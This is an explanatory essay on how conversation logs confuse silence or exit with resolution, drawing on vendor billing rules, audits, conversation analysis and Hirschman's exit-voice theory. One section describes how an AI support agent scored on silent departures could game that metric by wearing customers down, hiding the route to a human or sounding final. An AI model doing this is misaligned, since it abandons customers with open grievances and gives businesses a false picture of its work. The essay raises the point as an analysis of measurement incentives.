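# Telling disengagement and exit from resolution in conversation outcome data

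## What it means for a conversation to be resolved, calm or over

Conversation outcome data are records of how conversations ended. Shops, helplines, online platforms and researchers keep them for support chats, disputes and other difficult exchanges, and use them to judge whether the conversation helped. The counterpart, the person on the other side whose state or dispute is in question, often doesn't say whether it did. People stop replying, close the window or take their business elsewhere, and whoever keeps the record has to decide which outcome to enter.

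Suppose a buyer angrily asks a shop's AI agent for a refund on a pair of shoes. The agent replies with the returns policy, and the buyer never writes again. Intercom, a customer-service software company, covers this situation in the billing rules for its AI agent, Fin. If a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and "just leaves", Intercom counts an assumed resolution and charges the shop $0.99. (If Fin detects the frustration in time and passes the chat to a human, the shop pays nothing.) The buyer may have decided that the policy was fair, given up, or gone to the bank to reverse the payment, but the chat log looks the same in each case.

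### Resolution, calm, exit, disengagement and voice

A conversation is resolved when the counterpart considers the need or dispute behind it settled, and still does after a stated period, such as 30 days. The counterpart makes this judgement, so a correct answer from the agent does not resolve the conversation if the buyer still wants a refund. A conversation can be resolved without being calm. For example, a buyer who receives a refund mid-chat may have nothing left to ask for but stay on to insult the agent.

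A calm reading is a low score for anger, complaint or toxicity on a measure taken during or just after the conversation. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a typical scoring rule for calls. The scorer answers yes if the customer had a positive or neutral experience with no sign of dissatisfaction at the end, and "absence of complaints or pushback" is among the cues. Although this is a fair way to grade an agent's conduct, it is a poor test of whether the customer got a refund. A buyer who politely types an order number produces a calm reading while the claim is still open.

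Exit means that the counterpart stops taking part, for any reason, whether or not the matter is settled. A buyer who types an insult and closes the window has exited without calm or resolution. An exit can also come right after a calm stretch. In television and radio interviews that end in a walkout, Butler (2010), in *Walking out on air*, found few clues to the departure even seconds beforehand. The hostility became open only as the interviewee left, so the last answer might well have been rated calm.

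Disengagement is participating less without leaving, such as giving one-word replies or politely going along without agreeing. A buyer who answers "whatever" to four messages in a row is disengaged, but has not left, has no refund and is not calm. Voice is saying what is wrong in the hope of changing it. A buyer who writes three furious paragraphs, demands a manager and waits for the reply is using voice, but has not disengaged or left, is not calm and has no resolution.

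A quarrel can also be over without being resolved. In *Family Members as Third Parties in Dyadic Family Conflict*, Vuchinich, Emery and Cassidy (1988) studied 176 verbal conflicts from dinners that 52 families recorded at home. They counted a conflict as over after three consecutive turns without opposition. All the conflicts ended by that definition, but 64.5% ended in standoffs, in which the family settled nothing and moved on to another subject. One side gave in to the other in 22.1%, the two sides compromised in 9.3%, and somebody refused to go on talking or left the room in 4.1%. In the paper's worked example, a daughter argues about her plans for Saturday until her father orders the children to be quiet. After 2.3 seconds of silence, the mother changes the subject by asking him about a neighbour's big tomato.

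Those percentages should not be applied far beyond families, because a family has to sit down together again the next evening, unlike a shop and its customer. A standoff also doesn't prove that a grievance persists, since the coders could see that the subject had been dropped but not whether the daughter still minded an hour later. The finding does fit a wider pattern, though. In *Conflict Talk*, a review of research on arguments, Leung concludes that early studies overestimated how often quarrels end in resolution, mainly because of how researchers had collected the data. One influential study, for example, had used role play in a laboratory.

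### Closing and stopping

In *Opening up Closings* (1973), the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks asked how people manage to end a conversation. Turn-taking alone never ends one, because each time a speaker finishes, another may start. Simply falling silent doesn't end it either, because the other person attributes the silence to someone and looks for what it means, such as anger, brusqueness or pique.

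To close a conversation, the two people have to suspend the rule together, which they do in two stages. First, one of them offers a turn with no content, such as "O.K." or "We-ell", which gives the other a chance to bring up anything still unsaid. If the other passes as well, they exchange farewells. The farewell needs a reply because the reply shows the first speaker that the second has understood the proposal to end and goes along with it. The shortest proper closing on the telephone has four turns, an "O.K." from each person and then a "bye" from each. Saying goodbye without leaving room for an answer is a different act, which people hear as hostile.

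The free turn matters for outcome data because people sometimes use it to raise something they haven't yet mentioned. In one of the recorded calls, two people have spent a long time arranging a visit and are close to the end when the caller brings up terrible news, that somebody has died. A conversation that stops without a closing may never have offered the counterpart such a turn, so the absence of further trouble in the transcript is weaker evidence of resolution than it would be after a closing.

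A joint closing shows that both people agreed to stop talking, but they may still disagree about the refund. Even the agreement to stop is provisional. Schegloff and Sacks describe a call in which one speaker says hello again a second after the goodbyes, with nothing particular to say, because they did not feel like hanging up.

A walkout is the opposite of a closing. Dersley and Wootton (2001), in *In the heat of the sequence*, analysed three long arguments that one party ended by walking out. The complaints before the walkouts were about general failings of character, and later about how the people were behaving at that moment. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that one person can end a conversation while the dispute is still unresolved.

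Silence in a chat window doesn't always mean that someone is annoyed. Schegloff and Sacks worked mostly from telephone calls, and they limited their account to talk that people specifically start and have to end. People who share a living room or an office let talk lapse and resume without saying goodbye, and nobody takes offence. A message thread that stays open for days is probably somewhere between the phone call and the shared office. Many people may also not feel obliged to say goodbye to software.

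### The ways a conversation can end

The endings in the table overlap. A customer can confirm a resolution during a joint closing, and many silent exits are logged as timeouts.

| Ending | What happens | What the log usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Joint closing | Both sides wind up the talk and take leave | A farewell or equivalent from each side |
| Confirmed resolution | The counterpart says the matter is solved | An affirmative message, or a "solved" click |
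| Agreed disagreement | Both sides accept that they will not agree | Statements in the text; seldom a category of its own |
| Declared exit | The counterpart announces that they are leaving | A button press or parting message, with its time |
| Silent exit | The counterpart leaves with no farewell, thanks, complaint or other sign | Nothing after the last message |
| Departure from the platform | The counterpart stops using the whole service | Often nothing in the conversation; perhaps a closed account or a gap in purchases |
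| Dropped claim | The counterpart stops pressing the demand, and may go on talking | A change of subject, or a claim with no further entries |
| Timeout | The system ends the conversation after a fixed silence | An automatic closing message, at a time the rule dictates |

Confirmed resolution is safer than assumed resolution, where the case counts as solved because the counterpart left without asking for more help, but the words taken as confirmation can be ambiguous. Schegloff and Sacks pointed out that "ok" and "thank you" have other uses besides ending a conversation. In the Intercom forum thread *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, the user aestandante reported that customers answered Fin with "ok", "cool" or "got it" while they still had more to ask. A member of Intercom's support team replied that Fin was behaving as expected, since it can treat a positive acknowledgement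 after an answer as a confirmed resolution and close the chat.

An exit is clearest in the data when a participant explicitly declares it. In *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), participants played the buyer and seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with the language model GPT-4 standing in when no human partner turned up. After eight messages, either side could press a button to walk away. In one sample dialogue, the buyer presses it after insults and two incompatible settlement offers. The button press records who left, when, and that they had no deal, but not why they left. An impasse paid a fixed bonus of $0.70 out of a possible $3, so a player who expected less than that from the current offer had a reason to leave even if they weren't angry.

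*Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) describes customers who type their question while they wait in a queue. If a customer closes the app, the system logs the departure and its time. If a customer leaves without closing it, an agent eventually answers and gets no reply. A customer who stays, reads the answer and is satisfied without replying leaves the same timestamps. As far as the researchers know, every company counts both of these customers as served.

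When a conversation times out, the same silence from a customer can be labeled differently depending on what the software did last. Under Intercom's rules, a conversation is an assumed resolution if the customer goes silent after an answer from Fin, but abandoned, with no resolution state and no charge, if the customer goes silent after a clarifying question from Fin.

A real chat log can leave most outcomes uncertain. *What You Say Versus When You Say It* (Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov, 2026) examines 70,662 chats between customers and human agents at an American food-delivery company in late 2021. A canned closing message showed that the system had closed 27.3% of the chats, and the researchers estimate that about 19% of all the chats closed too early. Only 5,145 chats, roughly 7%, ended with an explicit sign of resolution from the customer, such as a "no" to an offer of more help or a "thank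 you", which is itself ambiguous. The researchers matched another 96 chats by hand to customers who came back within the hour to say they had been cut off. They classed the remaining 65,421 as uncertain.

When people leave a platform or drop a claim, this is usually recorded outside the conversation, if at all. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2021) followed buyers after their disputes ended and found that those who lost tended to buy less, while those who won went on buying. This difference would appear in the buyers' purchase histories but not in the dispute records. Even a purchase history could not show whether a buyer held a grudge or had become more careful.

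### From no complaint to no grievance

Counting the silent buyer as satisfied takes an argument, which people rarely write out:

1. The log contains no further complaint.
2. A person with a live grievance would have complained.
3. So the grievance is gone.

The premise that the customer made no further complaint is usually true of the log, but it covers only that conversation thread. Intercom stops counting a conversation as resolved if the customer later returns to it for more help. As a user of its forum pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), that correction misses a customer who emails or telephones three days later.

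Silence proves that a buyer is satisfied only if every buyer with a grievance would complain. Suppose that 60 out of 100 buyers have had their problem solved, and half of those 60 leave without a word. If all 40 buyers with a live grievance complain, the 30 silent buyers are all satisfied. If half of the 40 also leave without a word, there are 50 silent buyers, of whom 30, or 60%, are satisfied. That is the same share as among buyers in general, so the shop can't learn anything about satisfaction from silence. But in this second case, a shop that counted every silent departure as a failure would also be wrong about 30 of the 50 buyers.

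When people with a grievance keep quiet, it is often because leaving takes less effort than complaining, but sometimes the subject just never comes up. Schegloff and Sacks mention a meeting that engineering students at Columbia University arranged with their dean specifically to air complaints. Nobody aired any, and a student who had been there explained to a reporter, "The conversation never got around to that."

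When the evidence supports neither reading, the outcome should be recorded as unknown. Statisticians call an outcome missing when it exists but nobody recorded it, and censored when its timing is known only to fall before or after some observed moment. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) applies the idea of a missing outcome to 67 real conversations in which people asked an AI system for help with a purchase. In 49 of them, the user wrote nothing relevant after the advice. The study does not count these as lost sales, and it warns against reading its lack of reported purchases as a conversion rate of zero. It treats the one user who openly rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away the same way. That user may have booked a room elsewhere.

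## Why a person who leaves is scored as calm

Most measures of how a conversation went cannot record an unknown outcome. Analysts usually compute them from what the person wrote after a certain point, or from an event such as a transfer to a human or a return visit. A person who leaves provides neither, but the formula often gives a result anyway.

| Measure | Formula | Result if the counterpart sends nothing more |
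|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity after an intervention | (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n, where the t's are the toxicity scores of the n later messages | 0/0, which is undefined, or 0 if the analyst fills the gap with zero |
| Sentiment shift | Average sentiment of the last three messages minus that of the first three | Whatever the messages before the exit give |
| No follow-up request | Resolved if the agent answered and F = 0, where F is the number of later requests for help | Resolved |
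| No transfer to a human (containment rate) | 1 − (conversations transferred / all conversations) | Contained |
| No reopening within a time window | Resolved if R = 0, where R is the number of returns within W hours | Resolved |

### Toxicity after an intervention

A toxicity score is a number between 0 and 1 that a program assigns to a message, with higher numbers for more abusive ones. Suppose two forum users each post a message that scores 0.8, and a moderator steps in. One user leaves, while the other stays to work through the matter and sends three more messages, which score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

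The user who stayed averages (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.33. The user who left has no messages to average, but an analyst who fills empty cells with zero will record 0, the score normally given to a perfectly civil message. The user who left then appears to have improved by 0.8, and the user who stayed by only 0.47.

Scoring people who leave as zero can make a worse intervention look better. Suppose ten angry users get a patient message from the moderator, and all ten stay and average a toxicity score of 0.33. Another ten get a curt warning, after which six leave and the other four stay and average 0.6. Counting the six as zeros brings the second group's average down to 0.24, so the curt warning looks more effective, even though the messages sent after it were nearly twice as toxic.

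Analysts can instead leave the cell blank, but this drops the leaver from the average, which can bias it if leavers differ from stayers. They can also carry the last score forward, so that the leaver stays at 0.8. This assumes the person is still just as angry, which is no better supported than assuming they are calm.

A count of toxic messages in the next hour has no such gap, since someone who left sent none. This is a good measure for a forum that mainly wants fewer insults on its pages. It is misleading only when someone treats the zero as a measure of the person's mood.

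### Sentiment at the end of a conversation

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) measured how users' sentiment changed from the start to the end of conversations with the company's AI chatbot, Claude. It used 131,484 conversations, selected from about 4.5 million, in which people had come for things like personal advice, counselling or company. A language model rated the user's first three and last three messages on a five-step scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). On average, conversations ended slightly more positively than they began. The most common result was no change, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025).

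This measure can always be computed, because every conversation has last messages, but the user decides which ones are last by leaving. The researchers also limited the analysis to conversations with at least six messages from the user, so that there would be enough text to compare. That is reasonable, but it excludes anyone who gave up after the second reply or got what they needed that quickly.

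Disengagement can also look like improvement. The researchers told the model to rate text as neutral if it contained no clear sign of emotion. Someone who opens with three unhappy messages (−0.5) and ends with "ok", "I see" and "right" would probably finish at 0, a gain of half a point. That person may feel better, or may have stopped expecting help. Anthropic notes a milder version of this effect in a footnote, where people describe a problem in negative terms at first and may then discuss it in more neutral language.

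The model also had to ignore the subject of the conversation and rate only the surface emotion. The instructions give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. This is a consistent rule for rating language, but a high score is not evidence that a person is well.

Anthropic did not claim that the benefits last. The researchers wrote that they measured the language people used in single conversations, not their emotional states, and that they had no data on the same people over time. They still found the lack of clear negative spirals reassuring. The result supports that view for people who kept writing, but a person whose mood was getting worse could have closed the window without saying so.

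### Silence as a resolution

Customer-service companies even charge for conversations that customers leave in silence. Under Intercom's rule for Fin, a shop pays $0.99 when a frustrated customer leaves without saying anything, the same as when a customer writes "that helped".

The rule has two exceptions. Intercom deducts the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It also doesn't charge when the customer goes silent after a clarifying question, which makes sense because a question alone could not have solved the problem.

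The rule is hardest to defend when a customer has asked for a person. Some businesses set Fin to collect details before it hands a customer to a person. If the customer goes silent at that stage, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. But the customer has already indicated that the answer wasn't enough, so the log contains evidence against the resolution. Elsewhere on the same page, Intercom says it doesn't charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human at any point.

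Microsoft makes a similar distinction in Copilot Studio, its product for building AI agents. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, when a session with a generative agent times out, it counts as "abandoned" if the agent was waiting for the user's input and "resolved implied" otherwise. Developers can also set the outcome in a tool's code, including to "resolved confirmed".

Zendesk, a competitor of Intercom, adds a check of the transcript. Under its rules as of March 2026, a conversation with a standard messaging agent could count as an automated resolution only after 72 hours of inactivity and only if a language model rated the agent's response relevant. The conversation also had to end in one of a few ways, such as the customer saying the problem was solved or reaching the last step of a scripted answer. For its advanced agents, Zendesk used the model to assess from the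 conversation whether the agent had satisfactorily resolved the request. Any transfer to a human ruled out an automated resolution.

In *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* (2025), Zendesk vice president Marshall describes a customer who asks about the status of a refund and is told that refunds take five to seven business days. The conversation ends there, and Intercom's rule counts it as an assumed resolution. A model that reads the transcript could reject that label because the agent never looked up this customer's refund. But if the agent had written "your refund is on its way" and the money never came, the model would probably accept the conversation as resolved, because the transcript would look complete and wouldn't show what happened after the customer left.

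The wait can also be much shorter than 72 hours. For advanced messaging agents, Zendesk by default judged the conversation two hours after the customer's first message, although a business could extend this to 72 hours. A customer who wrote at noon and got an answer at 1:50 had ten minutes to object. Zendesk also counted the same person's contacts on different channels as separate interactions, so a complaint by email would not undo a resolution recorded in the chat.

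Sometimes a customer is silent because the business hasn't replied yet. In a comment thread on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a business reported checking 100 of its own tickets and finding that about 30% of the supposed automatic resolutions were wrong. It pointed out that its staff might take more than 72 hours to reply in peak season. Customers could still have been waiting for an answer when the time limit expired and their tickets were counted as resolved. The 30% comes from one business's informal check under an older version of the rules, so it shouldn't be generalised.

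### Containment, and the opposite mistake

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a human. In *Resolution rate optimization*, the customer-service AI company Ada objects that this rate does not distinguish a satisfied customer from one who got frustrated and gave up. Ada uses a model to judge whether the agent's handling was relevant, accurate and safe as well as contained. These criteria mostly describe the agent's conduct, so an agent can meet all four while the customer still wants a refund.

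Until May 2026, Zendesk's headline resolution rate counted only verified resolutions, where extra signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk then began to count contained conversations as well, which the AI agent handled with no human involvement or follow-up (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). Both versions of the rate divide by the same total, which also includes conversations that the agent passed to a human after helping and conversations in which it did nothing substantial.

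Suppose a business has 100 conversations, with U = 10, E = 30, C = 25 and V = 35. Its resolution rate rises from 35% under the old formula to 60% under the new one, even though no customer fared any differently. Zendesk told businesses to expect an increase, and it still bills only for verified resolutions. The old formula counted all 25 contained conversations as failures by the agent, and the new one counts them all as successes. Some of those customers probably got what they needed and some didn't.

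The US tax agency, the IRS, has managed to make several of these choices at once. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, looked at live chats with taxpayers who had unpaid balances or missing returns. Staff closed each chat with a code:

- "Resolved or deflected" covered both a satisfied inquiry and a referral to another part of the IRS.
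- "Disconnected" covered a taxpayer who left, a staff member who left and a broken connection, and it counted as unresolved.
- "Referred to ACS" meant that staff had told the taxpayer to telephone instead, and it also counted as unresolved.

If a taxpayer left before reaching a staff member, the IRS called the chat abandoned and kept it out of its performance analysis altogether.

Counting abandoned chats lowers the resolution rate considerably. For 2023 and 2024, the auditors found that 290,181 of all 635,684 chats, or 46%, were resolved. Without the 136,838 abandoned chats, the rate would be about 58%. Both figures are rough, since staff sometimes entered several codes for one chat or none, and the reports contained more codes than chats. Neither rate shows how many of the people who left had found the answer for themselves. A taxpayer who read the staff member's reply, understood it and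 closed the window could easily have been recorded as "disconnected".

A newer IRS measure, due by October 2026, adds up answered calls, answered live chats and closed paper cases to give a percentage of inquiries resolved. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, responded that such a measure has to capture whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved, not only whether the taxpayer reached an agent or a chatbot.

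### How researchers score AI mediators

Researchers who test AI systems as mediators face the same problem when a party stops replying. In two recent evaluations, language models played the parties, so the researchers could decide whether to let them leave.

Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, inserted a message from an AI mediator into each of 737 Reddit threads containing flame wars (long exchanges of personal attacks). Another language model predicted what the users would write next, and the researchers compared the new thread with the original for changes such as lower toxicity and better sentiment. The paper describes no option for a simulated user to stay silent or leave. This means there is always text to score, but a message that would drive a real user off the thread still gets a reply in the simulation, which may be polite.

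The mediators made the simulated replies less toxic and reduced the number of exclamation marks. Argumentativeness, a measure of disagreement relative to politeness, changed only slightly. So even among users who couldn't leave, the tone improved much more than the disagreement did. Li and colleagues call for testing mediation in realistic settings.

In Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, the goal is agreement instead of tone. The researchers built 40 scenarios from real conflicts, such as a hospital closure, and kept only those that ended in impasse three times out of three without a mediator. A judge model rates how far the parties agree on each topic from 1 to 5. The researchers rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and average them into a consensus score, S. They then compare the final score with a mediator to the final score of a matching run without one:

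Consensus gain = (S with mediator − S without) / (1 − S without) × 100

A gain of 100 means that the mediator closed the whole remaining gap. The best of the eight mediators they tested averaged 34.4.

A party in SoCRATES can walk away, which ends the run as an impasse. SoCRATES needed explicit stopping rules because language models tend to keep talking indefinitely. The consensus gain depends on the last rating for each topic, not on the impasse label, and that rating carries forward from the last turn that dealt with the topic. Suppose a mediator has brought two parties to a rating of 4 on one topic and 2 on the other, and then one of them walks out. The ratings rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, so S is 0.5. If the run without a mediator ended at 0.25, the gain is 33, close to the best mediator's average. Two parties still talking at the 100-turn limit with the same ratings would also get 33. The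 score would fall only if the judge read the parting message as a change of position on one of the topics.

This design is still much better than scoring by average toxicity. If a party leaves before agreeing to anything, the consensus score stays low, so the mediator gains nothing from the silence. The mediator also gets no credit for agreement that would have happened anyway, because the result is compared with an unmediated run. But in real life, partial agreement may not survive a walkout, since a concession on one topic often depends on getting something on another. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't score the parties' satisfaction, procedural fairness, the restoration of trust or emotional repair.

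### The incentive to discourage replies

If a company rewards a system when nobody replies, the system can earn more by solving problems or by making people less likely to reply. Take the hundred buyers from before. The agent solves the problem for 60 of them, and half of the other 40 leave without a word. If none of the 60 asks for anything else, the shop counts 80 resolutions. In general, the score is

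p + (1 − p)q

where p is the share of buyers whose problem the agent solves and q is the share of the rest who leave silently.

Solving ten more problems raises the score from 80 to 85. If the agent solves no more problems but three quarters of the dissatisfied buyers now leave silently, the score rises to 90. An agent could cause this by repeating the same policy until people give up, by making it hard to find a human, or by ending its answers in a way that sounds final. A company that keeps choosing whichever version of its agent scores highest may, without intending to, end up with one that people don't bother to answer.

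Intercom's exemption for questions creates a smaller incentive of the same kind. When a customer's message is unclear, Fin can guess at the meaning and answer, or it can reply with a question. Intercom earns $0.99 if the customer leaves after a guess, but nothing if they leave after a question. Checking the transcript weakens these incentives, because a poor guess may fail the check. It doesn't remove them, because a customer who has given up doesn't write the objection that would be some of the best evidence that the answer was wrong.

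The companies' documentation doesn't show that they act on these incentives. By default, Fin hands a customer to a human when it detects frustration, which costs Intercom the fee. Intercom also advises shops to set up rules for these transfers and lets them look up every conversation they paid for. A shop that finds angry customers among its paid resolutions can complain or change supplier.

### The case for counting silence

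There are still good practical reasons to count silence as a sign of resolution. It is easy to observe, and every conversation eventually ends in it. Only about 7% of the food-delivery chats that Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov examined ended with an explicit sign of resolution from the customer. A company that counted only those chats as resolved would report failure for many customers who were happy with the answer and saw no reason to say so.

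Surveys at the end of a chat don't easily solve this problem either, because they reach only people who are still there. Microsoft calculates its satisfaction score from the sessions in which users answered the survey, and TIGTA noted that taxpayers who abandon a live chat get no chance to give feedback. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported from the audit that the IRS hasn't offered any survey after live chats since September 2022.

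Defenders can also point out that a biased measure may still be useful for comparisons, which is true as long as the bias stays the same. If about half of dissatisfied customers leave silently every month, a rise in assumed resolutions probably means that the agent is solving more problems. The comparison fails when the company changes something that affects whether people leave, such as the agent's tone, the length of its answers or the button for reaching a human, and companies often want to test such changes.

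Deducting the charge when a customer returns is the strongest part of the defence, because it lets later evidence overturn the assumption. This gives a shop some protection against paying for answers that didn't work. But the charge is deducted only if the customer comes back to the same conversation, and a customer who buys from another shop or decides that $40 isn't worth another argument won't come back to it.

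## Exit and voice: what leaving says about a grievance

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked why some unhappy customers complain while others take their business elsewhere. The book is about decline in firms, organisations and states rather than single conversations, but it is useful for reading outcome data because it gives reasons why someone with an unresolved grievance would leave without mentioning it.

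### Two responses to decline

A customer who notices that a product is getting worse can stop buying it, which Hirschman called exit, or try to get it fixed, which he called voice. Voice ranges from faint grumbling to violent protest. An employee can resign or raise the matter with the boss, and a citizen can emigrate or demonstrate. Hirschman's exit is narrower than exit in conversation data, because everyone who exits in his account has noticed a decline and dislikes it.

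An organisation learns more when customers complain (voice) than when they leave (exit). Managers can see from falling sales that something is wrong, but not what. Hirschman noted that many people expect exit to be enough, since losing revenue should make managers concentrate on the problem. But managers still need to know what to fix, and a buyer can tell them by writing that the left shoe is a size smaller than the right one.

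Hirschman's best-known claim is that easy exit reduces voice. Few customers will argue with a shop if there is a good one next door. His political example was Latin America, where rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile. Governments across the region granted asylum so generously that he thought the practice could almost count as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". Exile reduced criticism within the country without changing the critics' minds about the ruler.

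The first people to leave may be those who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman described a publicly funded school where the teaching gets worse. Parents who care a lot about quality, and less about cost, move their children to private schools. Other parents may notice the decline but can't afford the fees. The school loses the parents who could have identified exactly where it was failing. Its funding doesn't depend on them, so it has little financial reason to improve. Hirschman concluded that a tight monopoly could be better for such a school than competition, since the demanding parents would have to stay and argue. If a support service loses users in the same way, complaints could become rarer and vaguer as the service gets worse.

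For Hirschman, loyalty is an attachment that stops people from leaving at the first disappointment, and so makes them more likely to speak up. It tends to be stronger when joining was difficult or expensive. Critics have pointed out that loyalty can also keep people quiet, for example when employees worry that a complaint will make them look disloyal. They also objected that exit and voice aren't strict alternatives. A customer can send an angry complaint and close the account in the same minute.

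### Neglect and disengagement

Hirschman's scheme doesn't clearly cover someone who stays but stops trying. Psychologists who applied it to couples added a fourth response, neglect, which means letting the relationship get worse.

*Responses to Dissatisfaction in Romantic Involvements* (Rusbult and Zembrodt, 1983) checked whether people's own accounts fitted the four categories. Fifty students at the University of Kentucky described a time they had become unhappy with a romantic relationship and what they did about it. Another 200 students ranked these responses by their similarity to a given example. From the rankings, the researchers computed a map on which similar responses lie close together. Two raters who had not seen the map then scored each response on 20 attributes, such as whether the person had discussed the problem with the partner.

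The attributes fell into four clusters that matched exit, voice, loyalty and neglect. Two dimensions separated them:

| | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Voice: trying to improve things | Exit: ending the relationship |
| Passive | Loyalty: waiting for things to improve | Neglect: letting things get worse |

A second study, which recruited adults in Lexington, Kentucky, by dialling random telephone numbers, produced similar categories, but the difference between active and passive responses was weaker. The exit region of the map included people who had not left but had hit their partner or started fights over trivial things, so Rusbult and Zembrodt widened exit to cover active abuse.

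Neglect is the closest match in this literature to disengagement, such as that of the buyer who answers "whatever" to four messages in a row. The match is imperfect because everyone who wrote an essay was unhappy with the relationship, while a person who sends one-word replies to a support agent may be unhappy or may only be busy. The neglect cluster also included hostile and cruel behaviour, whereas a disengaged customer is often polite.

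Loyalty and neglect are particularly hard to tell apart in a transcript because both are passive. "OK, I'll wait" could come from a customer who trusts the shop to sort out the refund or from one who has stopped expecting it. To find out which, someone would have to ask the customer what they expect to happen next.

### When complaining is worth the trouble

In a simple model, whether a dissatisfied person speaks up depends on four quantities. Suppose a buyer wants a refund and can either argue for it or leave. A fix is worth B to the buyer, and the best alternative, such as asking the bank to reverse the payment, is worth A. Let c be the time and irritation of complaining, and p the buyer's estimate of the chance that it will work.

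A buyer who leaves without a word gets A. A buyer who complains pays c in any case, gets B if the complaint works, and falls back on A if it doesn't. On average, complaining is therefore worth

pB + (1 − p)A − c

This is more than A only if

p(B − A) > c

With B = 10, A = 4 and c = 2, a fix would leave the buyer 6 better off than the alternative, so complaining is worthwhile only if p is above 2/6, or one third. A buyer who puts the chance at 40% can expect 4.4 from complaining and does so. A buyer who puts it at 30% can expect only 3.8 and leaves with the 4. Both buyers want the refund equally and differ only in how likely they think the shop is to listen.

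Hirschman's claim about easy exit follows from the same formula. If the alternative improves from 4 to 7, complaining is the better choice only if its chance of success is above two thirds. If the alternative is at 8 or above, complaining is not the better choice even if it is certain to succeed.

The formula also fits the demanding parents at the school. They would gain more than other parents from a repaired school, but they also value a private one more. If they value the repaired school at 20 and the private school, after fees, at 18, the gap is only 2. With c = 2, complaining would at best leave them no better off than switching, so they switch.

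The calculation assumes that the alternative will still be available after a failed complaint. If the bank's deadline passes while the shop is considering the complaint, the buyer could end up with nothing. In that case p has to exceed 60% for complaining to be the better choice, because 10p − 2 must be more than 4. Some people complain without expecting a fix, because they enjoy telling a company off or want to warn other customers. For them complaining is little burden or even a benefit, so they may do it when p is close to zero.

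### The exit, voice and loyalty game

The buyer's estimate of p should depend on what the shop gains by listening. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) includes the other side's choice in a game between a citizen and a government. The government has already taken something worth 1 from the citizen, for example by raising a tax. The citizen can leave, accept the loss and stay, or complain, which lowers the citizen's payoff by c. The government then either returns what it took or ignores the complaint. If it ignores the complaint, the citizen can leave or stay.

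E is what the citizen gets by leaving, and L is what the government gains from a citizen who stays.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen leaves without complaining | E | 1 |
| Citizen stays without complaining | 0 | 1 + L |
| Citizen complains, government gives in | 1 − c | L |
| Citizen complains, government ignores it, citizen leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Citizen complains, government ignores it, citizen stays | −c | 1 + L |

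Solving the game starts from the end. After the government has ignored a complaint, the citizen leaves only if E is above 0. A government that expects the citizen to stay anyway has no reason to give in, because it keeps both the benefit and the citizen. If it expects the citizen to leave, it gets 1 by ignoring the complaint and L by giving in, so it gives in only if L is above 1. The citizen anticipates this and complains only if the complaint will succeed and 1 − c is at least as good as E. This is the earlier threshold with B = 1, A = E and p = 1.

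The same game works for a shop that has refused a refund. Here the refund is worth 1 and complaining costs 0.2:

| Buyer's alternative (E) | Value to the shop of keeping the buyer (L) | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Complains and gets the refund |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Leaves silently, because the shop would ignore a complaint |
| 0.9 | 2 | Leaves silently, although the shop would have paid |
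| −0.1 | 2 | Stays silently, having nowhere better to go |

The shop refused the same refund in every row, but only one of the four buyers says anything about it. This is why Clark and colleagues warn against treating voice, or its absence, as a straightforward sign of what people want. A silent person may be content, or may be discontented but expect a complaint to fail.

In this game, a buyer's exit shows that the alternative is better than putting up with the loss. It doesn't show whether the shop would have given in or how badly off the buyer is. One buyer leaves for an alternative worth 0.9, nearly as good as the refund, so an analyst who recorded that exit as a serious failure would be exaggerating.

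The game can't show how many silent people are content, because it starts after the loss and everyone in it has a grievance. Clark and colleagues partly address this with an extended version in which the government first decides whether to take the benefit. It doesn't take the benefit from citizens it needs if they could credibly leave. Those citizens are quiet because they already have what they want, while citizens with nowhere to go are quiet because complaining would be useless. When everyone knows everyone else's position, nobody in the extended game complains, so complaint counts can't distinguish the most powerful citizens from the most helpless.

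Real people are less sure whether the government needs them, and Clark and colleagues show that this uncertainty leads some citizens to leave who would otherwise have complained successfully. The government then loses people it would have made concessions to keep. A shop could lose customers in the same way if its support page doesn't indicate that complaints ever succeed.

### Accidents, policies and East Germany

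Clark and colleagues disagree with Hirschman about why things get worse. Hirschman saw decline as an accident that managers would want to correct if they knew about it. In Clark and colleagues' game, the government has taken the benefit on purpose, so it learns nothing new from a complaint.

Support chats contain both situations. If an AI agent has misread an order number, the customer has good reason to think pointing this out will help, but if the agent has correctly explained that the shop doesn't refund worn shoes, the customer may see no point in arguing. Silence after a policy refusal is therefore probably weaker evidence of satisfaction than silence after a factual answer. A grievance also doesn't prove that the organisation was wrong. Clark and colleagues point out that officials who ignore the demands of special interests are as likely to get applause as criticism, and a shop may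 likewise be right to refuse a refund for worn shoes.

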